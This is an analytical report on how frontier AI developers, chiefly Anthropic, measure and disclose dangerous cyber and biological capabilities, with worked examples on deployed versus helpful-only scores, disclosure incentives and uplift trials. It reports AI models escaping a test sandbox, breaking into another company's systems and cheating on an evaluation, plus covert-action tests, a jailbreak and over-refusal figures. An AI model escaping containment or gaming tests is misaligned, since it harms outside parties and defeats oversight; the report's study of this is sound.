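Anthropic assesses its models under two documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, while its Frontier Compliance Framework responds to rules in California and the EU. The cyber tiers come from the compliance framework, and the chemical and biological thresholds, called CB-1 and CB-2, appear in both. In September 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 as follows:

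| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Tier 1 | Give meaningful help with attacks that use known techniques, though large operations still need people | Reached |
| Cyber Tier 2 | Carry out whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack | Not reached, but getting closer |
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Treated as reached |
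| CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Not reached |

None of these definitions contains a number. Anthropic does set thresholds for individual tests and calls a result beyond them "notable", but it does not base a decision on a notable result alone. Mythos 5.1 had notable results on both long virology tasks (0.81 and 0.87) and on the virology questions with images (0.58). Its result on the RNA design task, better than three-quarters of 57 human participants, was also notable.

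The RNA task is one of the tests for CB-2, yet Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, relying on experts who had worked with it. They found that the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and sometimes misreported the scientific literature. This approach is defensible because Anthropic regards its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, but it means that nobody outside the company can reproduce the decision from the scores. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, draws attention to this dependence on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

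A fixed cut-off would have its own problems, because a change in the test software can move a model across it. Anthropic recently updated its software for the virology questions so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. With the update, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Under a rule restricting every model that scored above 0.57, the update would have lifted the restriction on Opus 5 and imposed one on Mythos 5, although Anthropic sees no meaningful difference in the underlying abilities.

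Two models on the same side of a threshold can also get different safeguards. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as a CB-1 model and gives it the same protections as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 is also a CB-1 model, but Anthropic limits access to its biology research skills more strictly because of how advanced they are. Anthropic also added cybersecurity filters to the public version, even though Mythos 5.1 had only reached Tier 1.

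Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) links each of its thresholds to the safeguards the company plans and to stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. At the CB-2 threshold, it recommends security roughly equal to level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which would make even well-funded attackers unlikely to steal the model's weights. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors do not, so a score that crosses a threshold does not guarantee the safeguards that Anthropic considers adequate.

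The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls cyber the biggest driver of change in that report, even though the report gives it no chapter or formal rating. The compliance framework's tiers partly fill this gap.

### Other frameworks and the law

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from particular catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. Its safeguards depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one of those scenarios. As with Anthropic's definitions, this standard lets Meta take all the evidence into account, but reasonable people could disagree about whether the same scores show a substantial contribution.

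METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, singles out xAI and Magic for emphasising quantitative benchmarks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, includes a cyber tier for models that can solve, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. At that tier, the developer would have to check customers' identities before giving them access to the model's advanced hacking skills.

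A number like this is easier to check, but only if the rule also fixes the conditions of the test. Suppose a model solves 45% of the eight-hour challenges when it gets one attempt at each. That is below the line. If it gets two attempts, and each attempt has an independent 45% chance, it solves

1 − 0.55² = 70%

and is well above it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a standard for elicitation. Developers who sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art techniques, so that tests do not underestimate a model, and to match the effort they expect from people who might misuse it. Under METR's sample policy, which is based mainly on the code, independent evaluators get the most capable versions of a model, including versions with minimal safeguards. A developer that tested only its deployed product would fall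 short of this.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains in presenting its own. Outsiders can then compare a developer's decisions with its stated rules. In a proposal for wider regulation, Anthropic (2026) argues that developers should also have to publish summaries of their test results, and a risk report at least every six months.

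US federal guidance puts more weight on what a model adds to existing tools. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares its approach to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's "marginal risk" approach. On this view, a score of 80% is less alarming if an attacker could already do the same work with a search engine or an older model. CSIS recommends that tests specify who the attacker is, what that person already has, and which obstacle the model removes.

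The government is also building its own tests. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* mentions a White House order with a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release. Both would give officials evidence that the public does not see.

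### One model and three readers

An invented example shows how much choosing the right score matters. A developer tests a model on 200 dual-use security tasks and 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Blocked requests get no fallback answer.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only score | 160 of 200 tasks correct | 80% |
| Safeguards-off score | 140 of 200 tasks correct | 70% |
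| Deployed score | 40 of 200 tasks correct | 20% |
| Conditional accuracy of the deployed product | 40 of the 60 tasks it tried | 67% |
| Over-refusal | 25 of 100 harmless requests refused | 25% |

A security team considering the public product will buy it if it can do at least half of these tasks. The team needs the deployed score, which is 20%, so it should not buy. The helpful-only score, the safeguards-off score and the conditional accuracy are all above 50%, so relying on any of them would lead the team to buy a product that fails four tasks in five. The over-refusal rate could also mislead the team, because the product answers 75% of harmless requests but tries only 30% of the dual-use tasks, which are the work the team wants done.

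But if the team qualifies for a programme that removes the filters, it would get 70% of the tasks right and should buy. A purchase may also need conditions beyond a good score. CSIS advises government agencies to require repeated evaluations, incident reports, and a reassessment whenever a model's performance changes materially.

A regulator requires the developer of any model able to solve at least 60% of the tasks to show that its safeguards withstand attack before the public can use it. The rule concerns ability, so the regulator needs the helpful-only score, which is 80%, and the rule applies. If the regulator used the deployed score of 20%, it would let the model through without checking whether anyone could get past the filters.

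The safeguards-off score also leads to the right decision here, but it would lead to the wrong one for a slightly weaker model. If refusals removed one-eighth of the correct answers, as they do here, any model with an ability between 60% and 68.6% would score below 60%, and the rule would not apply. The conditional accuracy of 67% gives the right decision by luck. The model tried only 60 of the 200 tasks, so its ability on the full set could be anywhere from 20%, if it would fail all the others, to 90%, if it would solve them.

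Once the rule applies, none of the five numbers shows how well the safeguards work against someone determined to defeat them. Such evidence led to US export controls on Fable 5, which Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports were prompted by a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Even at a 1% failure rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, unless the company noticed the attempts and stopped them.

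The third reader assesses how much harm a thief could do with the model's weights. Under the assessor's rule, any model with an ability of 75% or more needs protection against state-backed attackers. A thief could bypass the company's filters and train away the model's refusals, so the assessor also needs the helpful-only score, which is 80%. Every other score in the example is below 75% and would lead the assessor to recommend weaker security. Even 80% could underestimate what a thief could achieve, since a skilled one might train the model further.

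| Scheme | Security team, buys at 50% | Regulator, acts at 60% | Theft assessor, acts at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only, 80% | Buys: wrong | Requires evidence: right | Strong security: right |
| Safeguards-off, 70% | Buys: wrong, unless it has special access | Requires evidence: right, but with too small a margin | Weaker security: wrong |
| Deployed, 20% | Does not buy: right | Requires nothing: wrong | Weaker security: wrong |
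| Conditional accuracy, 67% | Buys: wrong | Requires evidence: right by luck | Weaker security: wrong |
| Over-refusal, 25% | May buy: wrong | No basis for a decision | No basis for a decision |

### Why a developer might want two different scores

Customers and investors reward a developer for building a capable model, while regulators may respond to the same ability with restrictions. These groups often read the same document. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model's cyber skills as the strongest of any model it has released, and also places the model in the lower of its two risk tiers. Both statements can be true, but the first suits customers and investors and the second regulators.

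The economics paper *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, 1989) analyses this kind of situation, in which a speaker knows something that two listeners want to know. The speaker's claims are "cheap talk", meaning the speaker gives up nothing by making them and nobody can check them. Each listener hears the claim and then chooses an action. Farrell and Gibbons ask when listeners can believe the speaker, and whether it matters if the speaker talks to them together or separately.

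In an example of this idea with invented numbers, an AI developer that claims high ability instead of low earns 10 more units from customers if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the developer earns only 3 more, because disappointed customers soon leave. Either way, the claim leads to restrictions that cost 6 units.

| True ability | Gain from customers | Cost of restrictions | Net result of claiming high ability |
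|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Low | 3 | 6 | −3 |

If the developer has to make one public claim to both customers and the regulator, it does best by telling the truth. It gains from saying that a strong model is strong, and it would lose by exaggerating a weak one. If it spoke to each audience privately, it would always tell customers that the model was strong and always tell the regulator that it was weak, so neither could learn anything from its claims. Farrell and Gibbons call the effect of speaking publicly mutual discipline, because the presence of each audience keeps the developer honest with the other.

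Restrictions keep the developer honest only if they are neither too light nor too heavy. In this example, the developer tells the truth only when it would lose between 3 and 10 units from being restricted. If it would lose only 2, it always claims high ability, and if it would lose 12, it always claims low ability, even when the model is strong. A government that automatically imposed severe restrictions on every high scorer could therefore lose the honest reports it depends on.

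Farrell and Gibbons show that someone who would tell one listener the truth in private may not do so when a second listener can hear. For example, a developer might tell the government about a weakness in its safeguards but keep quiet if attackers would hear too.

In *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (1994), Frank Gigler finds a similar effect in company reports. A company knows how strong demand for its product is. It wants investors to think demand is high, so that it can raise money cheaply, and competitors to think demand is low, so that they will not expand. An unaudited report of high demand is believable because it attracts competition, which a company with weak demand could not afford. In Gigler's model, fear of competitors can therefore let companies say more, rather than less as people often expect, because investors have a reason to believe them.

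In both models, one public statement can be more credible than separate private ones. But AI scores differ from those statements in several ways.

Anyone can check a model's deployed score by running the public product, but usually only the developer of a closed model can run a helpful-only version. Outsiders therefore largely have to take the developer's word for the helpful-only score, and the regulator and the theft assessor need that score most. Giving outside evaluators access to the helpful-only version, as METR's sample policy does, would make its score easier to check.

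A developer can also publish several true scores for the same model. If they differ as much as Opus 4.7's two results on CyberGym, the developer could quote the higher one to investors and the lower one to a regulator without saying anything false. The opposing interests of the two audiences no longer keep the developer's claims in check if each audience hears only the score meant for it.

Developers can also change a score by changing how hard they try to elicit the model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. Nothing suggests that it did this on purpose, and Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low. But a developer close to a threshold would have a reason not to look for better techniques. The cheap-talk models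 assume that the speaker already knows the truth, whereas an AI developer has to work to find it out and can choose to stop early.

The developer often sets the threshold as well. Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2 on May 26, 2026. Two weeks later, it released Mythos 5 and judged that the model fell short of the revised definition. Anthropic says the new threshold tracks the real danger better, which may well be true. Still, there would be less room for doubt if an outside body set the threshold.

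### When better information can do harm

In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell proved that more informative evidence cannot make a single rational decision-maker worse off on average. He called one source of evidence more informative than another if a person could produce the second from the first by adding random noise. Someone with the more informative source can always add the noise and make the same decisions as someone with the other source, so their expected result is at least as good.

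Take the regulator from the start of the report, who counts the release of a harmless model as a gain of 5 and the release of a dangerous one as a loss of 30. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous. With no test, releasing a model is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2 on average, so the regulator restricts every model and gets 0. Now suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 20% of harmless ones. If the regulator releases only the models that pass, the average result is

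0.8 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.6

A perfect test would raise this to 0.8 × 5 = 4. The imperfect test still lets some dangerous models through, but it is better than no test.

Helpful-only scores depend on the model's ability, while deployed scores also depend on its safeguards, so the security team and the theft assessor needed different scores. Neither type is just a noisy version of the other, so Blackwell's result does not show that either is better. But a reader who has both scores and understands them can do at least as well as a reader who has only one, which is a strong argument for giving each decision-maker several labelled scores.

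Publishing the scores can do harm because attackers can read them too. Suppose an attacker has time to set up only one of two downloadable models. Without refusals, one can complete 80% of the attacks he has in mind and the other 20%. If he knows nothing about them and picks at random, he succeeds 50% of the time. If he reads the scores, he picks the stronger model and succeeds 80% of the time. The scores help him, as Blackwell's result predicts, and leave everyone else worse off. Publication can also show rival developers that a dangerous skill is achievable and encourage them to build it.

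Anyone deciding whether to publish the scores has to weigh what attackers gain against what defenders gain from the same information. If companies use the scores to prepare for the stronger model, publication could still reduce the harm. Publication is most likely to help attackers when a report gives details they can act on, such as which prompts got past a filter, and least likely when they could easily compare the models themselves.

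Blackwell's result also assumes that gathering evidence has no downside, which is not true of testing a dangerous skill. CSIS recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The test harmed an outside company, and the cheating made the result a less useful measure of skill.

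Regulators can get detailed results in confidence while the public gets a summary, as the US plan for classified benchmarking would allow. This keeps the details from attackers, but it also prevents public scrutiny of them, so private reports to a regulator need independent checks more than public ones do.

### How much benchmarks should count

A model can score well on many benchmarks and still lack the skill that matters for a decision. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR assessed whether the model could automate AI research, and Anthropic published the findings in its system card. METR relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, but it also ran a few tests of its own. The model was especially strong on tasks with a clear measure of success, but fell short of experts on the two tests that needed the most judgement.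 METR concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Developers can use limits like these to help argue that a model is safe. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Outsiders cannot check all the evidence because Anthropic redacted parts of the report. Anthropic argued in part that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Mythos 5.1 then became the first model to do better than Mythos Preview on some of Anthropic's tests of this skill, and on one of them it did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well. Anthropic kept its estimate at low, noting that it now uses a stronger model for monitoring. The argument concerns misalignment rather than misuse, but the same reasoning applies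 to dual-use skills. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough, the next model may not be safe for the same reason, and developers need tests that can still detect an increase in ability.

Many benchmarks can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Constantin cites David Slater, a founder of the security company Armadin, who said his company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater sells security testing, so he has an interest in saying existing tests are inadequate. But Stanford's 2026 AI Index also warned that tests meant to last for years were reaching their limits in months.

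Some important evidence comes from outside benchmarks. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of a higher score. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. A deployed score reflects the filters as testers found them, so it would not reveal a gap they did not test.

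Experts can notice weaknesses that a benchmark would miss, but a decision based on the judgement of a few experts may depend heavily on who they are. When three chemistry experts tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5.1, two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for measuring uplift, which is how much a model increases what a person can do. They recommend comparing people who work without AI, people who work with it, and the AI working alone. The first group still has a search engine and other ordinary tools. The main measure is a ratio:

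U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

A U of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a U of 5 means people do five times as well with it. Testing the AI alone shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on its answers. Real weapons tasks would be too dangerous, so researchers have to use safer substitutes and check that results on them predict results on similar tasks.

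Two studies that CSIS describes show how a regulator could misread a result. In one, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for producing a virus if they used an AI model instead of the internet alone. In the other, 153 people attempted laboratory work, and AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed several stages. A regulator who saw only the first study might have concluded that the models could help novices produce a virus, but that study measured only whether novices could write a protocol.

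Someone with 4.7 times the odds of success is less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed, and the exact increase depends on the success rate without AI. If 10% of people could write the protocol without AI, 34% could do it with AI, a U of 3.4. If 50% could do it without AI, about 82% could do it with AI, a U of 1.6.

The laboratory result is weak evidence of safety if very few people finish the task. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest dangerous effect, for example a U of 5. If 2% of people succeed without AI and 10% with it, that takes roughly 220 people in each group, far more than in a trial of 153. If the rates are 10% and 50%, fewer than 30 in each group are enough. They therefore warn against treating a non-significant result as proof that a model has no effect.

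Developers' own trials are often much smaller. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. In a standard one-sided rank test, the difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the chemist with the model did better in at least 19 of the 21 possible pairs of one chemist from each group. A trial of this size can detect a very large effect but could easily miss a moderate one.

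The ratio can also misrepresent danger. A model that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 1% has a U of 10, while one that raises it from 40% to 80% has a U of 2. If 1,000 people attempt the task, the first model adds nine successes and the second adds 400. Policymakers need the two success rates as well as the ratio.

Uplift trials can take months, and developers release new models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using results from earlier trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running a new trial when the prediction is high or needs checking. This makes benchmarks useful as a first test that costs less than a trial. The prediction could fail if a new model helps people in a way earlier models did not, or if models already score near the maximum on the benchmarks it uses.

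Trials with human participants suit biology better than cybersecurity. A biological attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, so a model's exam score doesn't measure much of what determines success. In cybersecurity, a model can sometimes carry out most of an attack by itself. If it can break into a realistic, well-defended network without help, regulators don't need a human trial to know that it is dangerous.
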